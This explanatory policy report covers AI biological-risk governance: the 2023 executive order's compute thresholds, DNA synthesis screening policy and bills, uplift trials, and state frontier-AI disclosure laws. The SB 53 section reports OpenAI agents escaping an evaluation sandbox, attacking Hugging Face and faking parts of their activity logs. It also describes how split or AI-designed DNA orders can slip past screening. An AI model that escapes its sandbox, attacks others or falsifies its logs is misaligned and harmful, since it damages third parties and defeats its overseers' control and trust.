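A developer cannot know what a model will be able to do before training it, so the order used computing power as a provisional trigger for reporting. Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications). Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that level, so the threshold was aimed at future models. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. These specialised models can be powerful in biology at a much smaller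 size than a general chatbot.

A developer above either threshold had to keep the government informed about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from sophisticated threats;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, and how they were secured;
- the results of its red-team tests and the steps it had taken to make the model safer.

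NIST was to write testing guidance. Until it did, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and models copying themselves. This left a gap, because a developer that had run no biological tests had no biological results to report.

Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full speed, a cluster of that capacity could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

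Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The reports went to the government and did not have to be public. The reporting requirement did not give officials power to block a release, so the order fell well short of the pass-or-fail testing that Amodei had requested. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finalised it when Biden left office.

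### The synthesis framework of 2024

The order also addressed the materials an attacker would need. It gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 180 days to write a framework for screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Agencies that fund life-science research then had another 180 days to require their grantees to buy these materials only from sellers that followed the framework.

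The office published the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024, close to the deadline. Sellers that adopted it would compare each order with known dangerous sequences, check that the customer had a legitimate use for it, keep records and report suspicious requests. Makers of benchtop synthesizers had similar duties. Screening would at first cover orders of at least 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA. The minimum would fall to 50 in October 2026, making it harder to avoid detection by ordering a dangerous gene in short pieces.

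The framework had the advantage of not depending on how good anyone's AI safeguards were, but it worked only through research grants. A seller could ignore it and keep serving customers who had no federal funding.

### Two trials with the models of 2023

The two best-known early experiments on uplift were published in final form in January 2024, after Biden had signed the order. Neither found a statistically significant effect.

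*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an experiment run for the research organisation RAND. Fifteen teams of three people each played attackers in one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult planning a global catastrophe. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an attack plan. Four teams had only the internet, while the other 11 also had one of two AI models from summer 2023.

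Experts in biology and security scored each plan's biological and operational feasibility from 1 to 9. RAND combined the two scores with a geometric mean because an attack fails if either part fails. A plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for operations therefore received 3, instead of the 5 an ordinary average would give.

The main comparison covered 12 teams with similar mixes of skills. Four teams used each of the two models, and four had only the internet. The forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* quotes the results. Teams with one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower. If the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced gaps at least this large 87% and 25% of the time, respectively.

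*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes the second experiment, for which OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned members of each group to use either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4. The biologists given GPT-4 used a research version that would answer dangerous questions directly. Participants answered questions about each stage of an attack, from choosing a pathogen to releasing it.

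On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant under the strict test that OpenAI used because it was measuring several outcomes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the test's strictness hid a worrying result among the biologists. Taken at face value, the scores suggest that GPT-4 helped people with training more than beginners, the opposite of what the warnings about novices implied.

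### Why the null results did not settle the forecast

Amodei had said that 2023 models were unreliable and that the danger would come with those of 2025 or 2026. A finding that 2023 models gave little help was consistent with both claims, though it did not support the forecast. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models they tested, but they did not measure how far beyond.

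The experiments were also too small to detect modest effects. If a single RAND team had scored three points higher, the average for its group of four teams would have risen by 0.75, more than either gap in the results. RAND acknowledged that differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to a model. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that policymakers should not treat the two experiments as conclusive because of such limitations.

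Both experiments also tested knowledge and planning on paper, not laboratory skill. In early 2024, officials had good evidence that there was no immediate emergency, but very little evidence about what the risk would be in 2026.

### The revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of other Biden policies. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to find and undo actions taken under the old order that hindered American leadership in AI. The White House's stated reasons, which did not address the evidence on biological weapons, were that Biden's requirements were unnecessarily burdensome and would stifle innovation, and that AI should be free of ideological bias. The 2024 Republican platform had included similar complaints.

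The reporting duty and the unfinished rule meant to make it permanent ended with the order. This left federal officials without a standing legal right to developers' biological test results four months before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections.

Other parts lasted longer because they did not depend on the order. NIST's published guidance stayed available. The US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, kept its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The synthesis framework also remained in place until a May 2025 order required officials to revise or replace it. The companies' 2023 commitments were separate from Biden's order and were written to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

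### The forecast against the ratings of 2025

In March 2025, 20 months after the hearing, Anthropic's evidence was still mixed. Its *Strategic warning for AI risk* reported that the company's latest model had given novices some uplift in a small study, but that even the best plan written with the model's help contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world.

Anthropic and OpenAI issued precautionary ratings for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and ChatGPT agent in July 2025, around the start of the period Amodei had named. He was broadly right about when developers would stop being able to dismiss the risk, but he had warned of systems that could fill in all the missing pieces. In issuing their ratings, the companies said only that they could not rule out significant help to people with basic training.

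The ratings do not independently confirm the forecast either. Anthropic made the prediction and then rated its own model, so the same assumptions could have influenced both. OpenAI's agreement is stronger evidence because OpenAI competes with Anthropic, but its rating was precautionary too, and the two companies started from a shared concern. Anthropic has noted that every frontier developer's safety framework mentions biological risk.

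An independent test would require outsiders to choose the tasks, get access to the model without its safeguards, and compare novices working in a real laboratory with and without the model's help. Neither company had results from a large trial of that kind when it issued its 2025 rating.

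## DNA synthesis screening, 2025 to 2026

A DNA seller can refuse a dangerous order regardless of whether the buyer learned what to ask for from a chatbot or from a doctorate in virology. Officials could therefore tighten screening before settling how much AI models help novices. In May 2025, President Trump told them to tighten it, and the White House issued the resulting policy in November 2026.

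### How a seller checks an order

A customer sends a genetic sequence to a company as a computer file, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Before building anything, a company that screens orders uses software to compare the sequence with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The company also checks that the customer is a real person or institution with a plausible use for the material. If the software finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the purpose before deciding whether to fill the order, according to *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* by Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies.

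A match between a DNA order and a dangerous organism's sequence often has an innocent explanation. Vaccine researchers order pieces of dangerous viruses, and harmless microbes share many genes with harmful relatives. A seller might quickly approve a fragment of an influenza gene for a university flu laboratory but hold the same order from a buyer who gives no institution or explanation. Software cannot make that decision alone, so screening takes staff time and delays some orders.

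DNA synthesis screening developed without a legal requirement. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and to the screening software that private developers wrote a few years later. In 2009, several sellers of synthetic DNA formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol. Gammack's company also follows the protocol, but he calls the arrangement largely an honor system.

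The most obvious weakness in DNA synthesis screening is a seller that doesn't screen its orders. Such a seller saves the cost of screening and may win orders that more careful competitors reject. Sellers that do screen can miss a split order, in which a buyer divides a dangerous sequence into pieces that each look harmless. If the buyer orders the pieces from different companies, no company sees the full sequence.

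A newer problem is that AI design tools are good at proposing proteins that do the same job as a known threat but have noticeably different sequences. Most screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, so it can miss these variants. In a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used openly available protein design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern. Some of the four screening programs they tested missed many of the variants. After software updates, the programs on average flagged about 97% of the variants that the researchers judged most likely to keep their original function.

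The researchers designed the proteins on computers but didn't make them, so nobody knows how many of the undetected variants would have worked. They began the project in 2023, and design tools have improved since. The study showed that screening software can fall behind AI and that the software's developers can fix it. It had little bearing on what a chatbot can teach a novice, because it used specialised tools that require an understanding of proteins.

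### The May 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", on 5 May 2025. The order mainly concerned gain-of-function research but also gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework. In a response to the order, EBRC (2025), a research consortium for engineering biology, quotes the instruction to find "a commonsense approach" that "effectively encourages" sellers to adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. This wording did not require sellers to adopt it. The order also asked for a legislative proposal, since the president cannot use research grants to impose screening on privately funded buyers.

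On 23 July, shortly before the deadline, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of policies meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. Its biosecurity section acknowledged that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens. It recommended requiring every institution with federal research funding to use sellers that screen orders and verify customers, with the government enforcing this instead of accepting sellers' own assurances. It also called for a way for sellers to share data about suspicious customers, and for CAISI to work with national security agencies to evaluate frontier models for biological and other security risks.

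The plan shows that the administration had accepted a link between AI and DNA orders within months of revoking Biden's executive order. However, the plan's recommendation was not binding, and the government missed the August deadline for the new framework. More than a year later, agencies still had to revise or replace the old document, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page maintained by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Jon Ossoff asked the White House science office whether it was considering tighter rules and what authority it needed from Congress (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026).

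The delay left sellers preparing for a standard that the government had already promised to replace. Under the 2024 framework, they were due to start screening for sequences with dangerous functions on 13 October 2026, even if those sequences didn't resemble any on a government list. This would have addressed the weakness that the Microsoft team had measured. But on 2 October, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) pointed out that officials had not issued the guidance they had promised on how to do this. The White House replaced the framework on 5 November.

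Officials had finished another part of the order sooner. In July 2026 the White House science office approved a new policy on high-risk research, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

### The policy of November 2026

The new screening policy came out on 5 November, 15 months after the order's deadline. From October 2027, when the policy takes full effect, people who receive federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. As the Nuclear Threat Initiative explains, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides with software that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also send test orders to see whether the checks work. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely attested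 to their own compliance.

The policy is also stricter about benchtop machines. A new synthesizer must block any print job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives universities a strong reason to police their purchasing.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays interviews that *Science* conducted with three specialists. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but said that buyers could still split orders among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that many benchtop machines are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange these machines, but doesn't require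 it.

The policy covers only buyers with federal money, but Esvelt hopes that suppliers who build a screening system for those buyers will use it for all their customers. Many probably will, because running two systems is inconvenient. A supplier whose customers are all privately funded does not have this reason to screen. Officials wrote in the policy that they want all orders screened, but they provided no way to enforce this.

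### The Cotton-Klobuchar bill

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to close that gap on 29 January 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would apply to anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States, including foreign companies. It would not require American companies to screen their exports.

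The Commerce Secretary would have one year from enactment to write the rules. Sellers would then have to:

- screen orders against an official list of sequences of concern, which the department could expand quickly when researchers found a new threat;
- verify that customers are who they claim to be and have a legitimate purpose;
- be able to send information about suspicious orders to a shared system that looks for split orders across companies, without exposing customers' private data;
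- submit to audits and unannounced test orders.

The shared system is the bill's main technical advance over the November policy, judging by the Nuclear Threat Initiative's description of that policy. If a buyer ordered a third of a dangerous sequence from each of three companies, each company might see nothing wrong, but a system that received information from all three could detect that the pieces belonged together. This would work only if the pieces looked suspicious enough for the companies to submit them, or if the rules required companies to submit a wide range of orders.

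The bill also makes concessions to industry. Universities and other institutions with good records could get faster reviews, and sellers could skip the customer check for clearly harmless products. A seller that failed an audit would have a grace period to fix the problem before the Attorney General could sue, and damages would be capped at $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company. Senator Cotton's office lists the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies among the bill's endorsers.

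The essay *AI Can Already Evade DNA Synthesis Screening* (2026) criticizes the bill for failing to address AI-designed sequences. The bill does direct NIST to develop guidelines for judging new sequences and to build prototype models that predict what a sequence does. But sellers would have to screen only for sequences on the official list, and nobody can list every variant that an AI tool might produce. The criticism is therefore fair as a description of what sellers would have to do when the rules first took effect. The bill requires a review at least every two years, when the department could add function-based screening if the tools are good enough.

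In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) put more weight on another part of the bill, which would give the White House 90 days to assess federal biosecurity oversight as a whole. In their view, the basic problem is that no one in the US government is clearly accountable for biological risks.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and was still pending in mid-November. House sponsors did not introduce a companion effort, H.R. 10197, until 31 August, when the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Legis1 reports that members of the House biotechnology caucus did not intend to push new legislation before the end of the year. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends in early January, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative is already aiming for a merged version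 early in the next Congress.

In July the House passed a weaker bill, H.R. 3029, which would place no requirements on sellers. It would direct NIST to study screening and bring companies and researchers together to write voluntary standards, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. The bill would also authorise $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031, and the Senate received it on 21 July, according to BillTrack50. The money would help with the shortage that worries Endy, although Congress would still have to appropriate it.

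California acted before Congress when Governor Gavin Newsom approved AB 1864, a law on makers of gene synthesis equipment and sellers of synthetic DNA, on 30 September (GovBuddy, *AB 1864*, 2026). The 18 May version would have barred manufacturers from selling benchtop machines in the state unless they followed the 2024 federal framework, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026). Tying a state law to that framework is risky because the federal government can replace it, as the White House did five weeks after Newsom signed.

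### The AI developers' letter of June 2026

On 3 June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI joined dozens of scientists, former officials and DNA company executives in a public appeal to legislators. Mint reports that two Washington think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress, organised the appeal. FAI published the text in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

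The signatories asked Congress to make screening mandatory during the current session, both for sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA and for makers of synthesis machines. They also wanted sellers to keep records of orders and sequences so that investigators could trace a threat that got past screening, including one assembled from pieces that looked harmless separately. The Cotton-Klobuchar bill, as introduced, has no explicit requirement to keep such records. The signatories praised the legislative efforts under way without naming a bill, and they encouraged states to base their requirements on existing federal and industry guidelines to avoid conflicting laws.

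They wrote that AI systems now do better than virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields, but they called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed". They saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would "meaningfully erode". They added that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI, which helps explain why Amodei's name appears alongside that of Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher known for his scepticism about claims made for AI.

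The duties proposed in the letter would fall mainly on companies that make DNA or synthesis machines. AI developers would not have to test a model, add a safeguard or tell the government anything. The letter was therefore much easier for an AI executive to sign than the compulsory safety tests of AI models that Amodei requested from the Senate in 2023, which would have bound his own company. But the chief executives of Twist and Ansa, whose companies would bear the new duties, also signed, so it would be too cynical to treat the letter only as a way of passing the burden to someone else. Screening also catches orders from people who used a model with no safeguards, which no rule on Anthropic or OpenAI could do.

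Josh Wentzel of FAI told Mint that the proposal was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial", but neither mandatory bill had passed either chamber by mid-November. It is hard to point to any federal action that the letter clearly caused. H.R. 3029 passed the House seven weeks after the letter, but its sponsors had introduced it in April 2025, and the White House policy carried out an order from before the letter.

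### What screening costs, and who pays

Gammack concedes that screening is expensive and sometimes forces a company to turn away revenue. Small sellers pay more per order. If the software, staff and audits cost $100,000 a year, a seller that fills 100,000 orders pays $1 per order, while a start-up that fills 500 pays $200. A $750,000 penalty that a large company could absorb might also bankrupt a small one. Established companies that already screen would gain from a rule that raised their new competitors' costs, which would be a form of regulatory capture.

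Start-ups that buy DNA could also face delays, because the bill's faster review is for institutions with a record of legitimate work, which new companies lack.

Supporters reply that a small seller can hire a specialist screening company instead of building its own system. Hopkins recommends expanding that industry in the United States. The bill would also let sellers ask the Commerce Department for technical help with ambiguous orders. Some supporters have a financial interest in sellers hiring screening companies. Aclid, which sells screening software, endorsed the bill, and its chief executive signed the June letter.

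A stronger reply is that careful start-ups already pay for screening while their less careful competitors do not, and a universal rule would remove that disadvantage. Screening still wouldn't be cheap, and the burden would depend on details that Congress has left to the Commerce Department, such as how many harmless products are exempt and how often auditors visit.

### Tests of what models know

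The signatories' claim about virologists fits the results of the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. The test has 322 difficult questions, some with images, about problems that arise in virology laboratories. Virologists who could use the internet answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialities correctly. OpenAI's o3, a model released that month, scored about 44% and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their fields.

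This is good evidence that models contained some of the troubleshooting knowledge that people usually learn from experienced colleagues, though not that a novice could use it. The result probably understates how much of this knowledge the best models of 2026 contain, because o3 was about 14 months old when the letter appeared.

In a study released in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared novices who answered biology questions with and without AI models and reported that access to a model made them 4.16 times as accurate. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical essay on the study, points out that accuracy rose only from 5% to 17%. (Those rounded scores give a ratio of about 3.4.) Most of the novices' answers were therefore still wrong, and all of the work took place on computers. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the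 safeguards. That should worry developers more than the multiplier does, though it measures what participants reported and not how dangerous the information was. The study used models that predate the spring 2026 releases.

### The laboratory trial

The research group Active Site ran the kind of experiment that both companies had lacked when they issued their precautionary ratings. In summer 2025 it recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time. The participants attempted hands-on tasks modelled on parts of the process of rebuilding a virus from its genetic code.

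The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* attributes the low success rates to the difficulty of the tasks, the short time available and the participants' inexperience.

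Because so few people succeeded, the main measure could detect only a very large effect. Even if the models had doubled the number of successes from five to ten, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The separate tasks were more informative. People with AI models did better in four out of five, and the gap was widest in cell culture, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without. That result fell just short of significance.

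The researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success by a quarter, made no difference or more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance. Active Site concluded that AI probably had no large effect in mid-2025 but showed signs of helping modestly.

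Officials would do better to read the first result and the 1.4 figure as describing the same small benefit, measured imprecisely, than to quote only one of them to dismiss or amplify the developers' warnings. The models tested were more than a year old by autumn 2026. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the models of 2026, including those that Anthropic judges capable of giving novices meaningful help.

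### Is laboratory skill the real barrier?

The trial supports the long-standing objection that the main obstacle to making a biological weapon is practical skill rather than knowledge. If so, a model could double its score on virology questions without making an attack noticeably more likely.

Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later read the transcripts of participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Some novices may have failed partly because of this advice, and not only because they were inexperienced. Developers can fix bad advice much more easily than they can give someone years of practice, so the finding gives less reason to be reassured about later models. It also shows that the models of 2025 were less useful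 in a laboratory than their test scores suggested.

The trial also left out trained biologists who lack a single technique, the people who might gain the most. They already know how to keep cells alive and can tell when advice makes no sense, and they might learn the missing technique from a model. A trial of novices cannot measure that benefit, and a trial of experts would be harder to run because their skills vary so much that the randomized groups would need to be large.

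The objection matters less for screening than for AI safeguards. If skill is the main barrier, the people to worry about are those who already have it, and they still need materials. Esvelt hopes that universal screening would make it harder for a skilled person acting alone to obtain dangerous DNA. Gronvall agrees that screening is necessary but calls it one measure among many, because people can also modify existing DNA instead of having it made from scratch. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against a pandemic whether it began in a laboratory or in nature.

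## Disclosure laws in the US states and the European Union

While DNA screening bills were pending in Congress, state legislators wrote bills to regulate AI developers. California's first such bill failed in 2024. By July 2026, three states and the European Union had passed laws requiring developers to report some of the information they had been reporting voluntarily.

### SB 1047 and its veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as in Biden's executive order. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon that a model had materially helped someone create or use. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether the model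 carried out the attack or gave a person precise instructions for it.

The bill would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them, The Hill reported. Developers would also have needed a "kill switch" to shut a model down and would have been legally liable for harms their models caused, according to Michigan Public (2024). Mission Local reported that the bill would have required annual audits by outside firms.

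Anthropic and OpenAI had both published research on biological misuse, but they disagreed about California's SB 1047. OpenAI opposed it and said such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, received many of them, and told Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, supported the bill, while Meta and Google objected. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom, calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical".

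Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also said the bill's requirements could burden California's leading AI companies.

The point about smaller models has some merit in biology, but Biden's order had addressed it by setting a lower threshold for biological models, and Newsom could have asked for the same. A year later he signed a law that used the 10^26 threshold, with no lower one for biology.

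### Who SB 53 covers

That law was SB 53, Wiener's second bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one whose corporate group also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $80 million in revenue that trained such a model would have to report serious incidents but would not have to publish a safety framework.

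The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that only a handful of today's models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The firm adds that California's law applies to any developer whose models Californians can use, wherever the company is based.

SB 53 is concerned with "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

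- provided expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's cyber clause is much narrower than its biological one. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, a human is overseeing the model, so the clause arguably does not apply, no matter how much damage the attack does. SB 1047 would have covered the same attack if the model had given precise instructions. SB 53 therefore leaves out much of the cyber misuse that developers have warned about.

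The biological clause exempts information available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer could argue that this exemption covers a model that only gathers published methods. The argument would be weaker for a model that diagnoses a novice's failed experiment, because the novice could not get that diagnosis from a textbook.

### What a developer must publish

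Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets and assesses its capability thresholds, what protections it applies when a model reaches one, how it uses outside evaluators and how it secures its models against theft. The company chooses the thresholds, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

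Companies must review their frameworks every year. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so the public may not learn that a company has weakened a commitment until after the change.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of any outside evaluation. A system card with this information is enough. The developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it has removed and keep the full version for five years.

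The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An official who reads "cannot rule out" in a system card now has some legal assurance that the company is not hiding a clearer result.

### What the state receives in confidence

Large developers send confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

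All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

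If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The emergency office can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government.

A large developer that breaks these rules, including by failing to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can sue to collect it. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. The law sets no such penalty for smaller developers, even if they fail to report an incident.

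### The first test of SB 53

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was the first prominent test of SB 53's reporting rules, though it was not misuse, because nobody had instructed the agents to do this.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the statute covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

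The wording leaves room to argue that the incident qualified. The category for deceptive models does not require an injury, and it excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was measuring hacking ability, and Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. But the deception would also have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the state's officials evidently did not think the incident met the definition.

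Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The public cannot easily find out, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the emergency office does not have to start publishing anonymised annual summaries until January 2027.

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. His view is plausible, because the bill's 72-hour reporting rule covered models that acted without a user's request in ways that raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, have since called for SB 53 to be stronger.

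California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September and continued to monitor the industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the practices he considers risky.

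The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other statutes, so an argument based on SB 53 remains possible. No separate penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by mid-November.

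Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about such attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the office and published detailed technical and independent reports. It also said the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

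### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of catastrophic risk and its rules for frameworks and transparency reports match California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so the act has the same narrow cyber clause.

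New York differs more in who enforces the law. The act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules without new legislation. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must also file a statement identifying the company and its owners before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and pay a share of the office's costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) says the final version cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level.

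New York's legislature at first required outside audits, but negotiators removed the requirement after heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept an audit requirement in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*.

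| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
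| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois audit applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. An auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and kept its own commitments. If a developer promises to restrict any model that scores above 80% on a virology test, the auditor can check that it ran the test and imposed the restrictions. The auditor does not have to decide whether 80% was a sensible threshold, so a company with lax commitments could pass.

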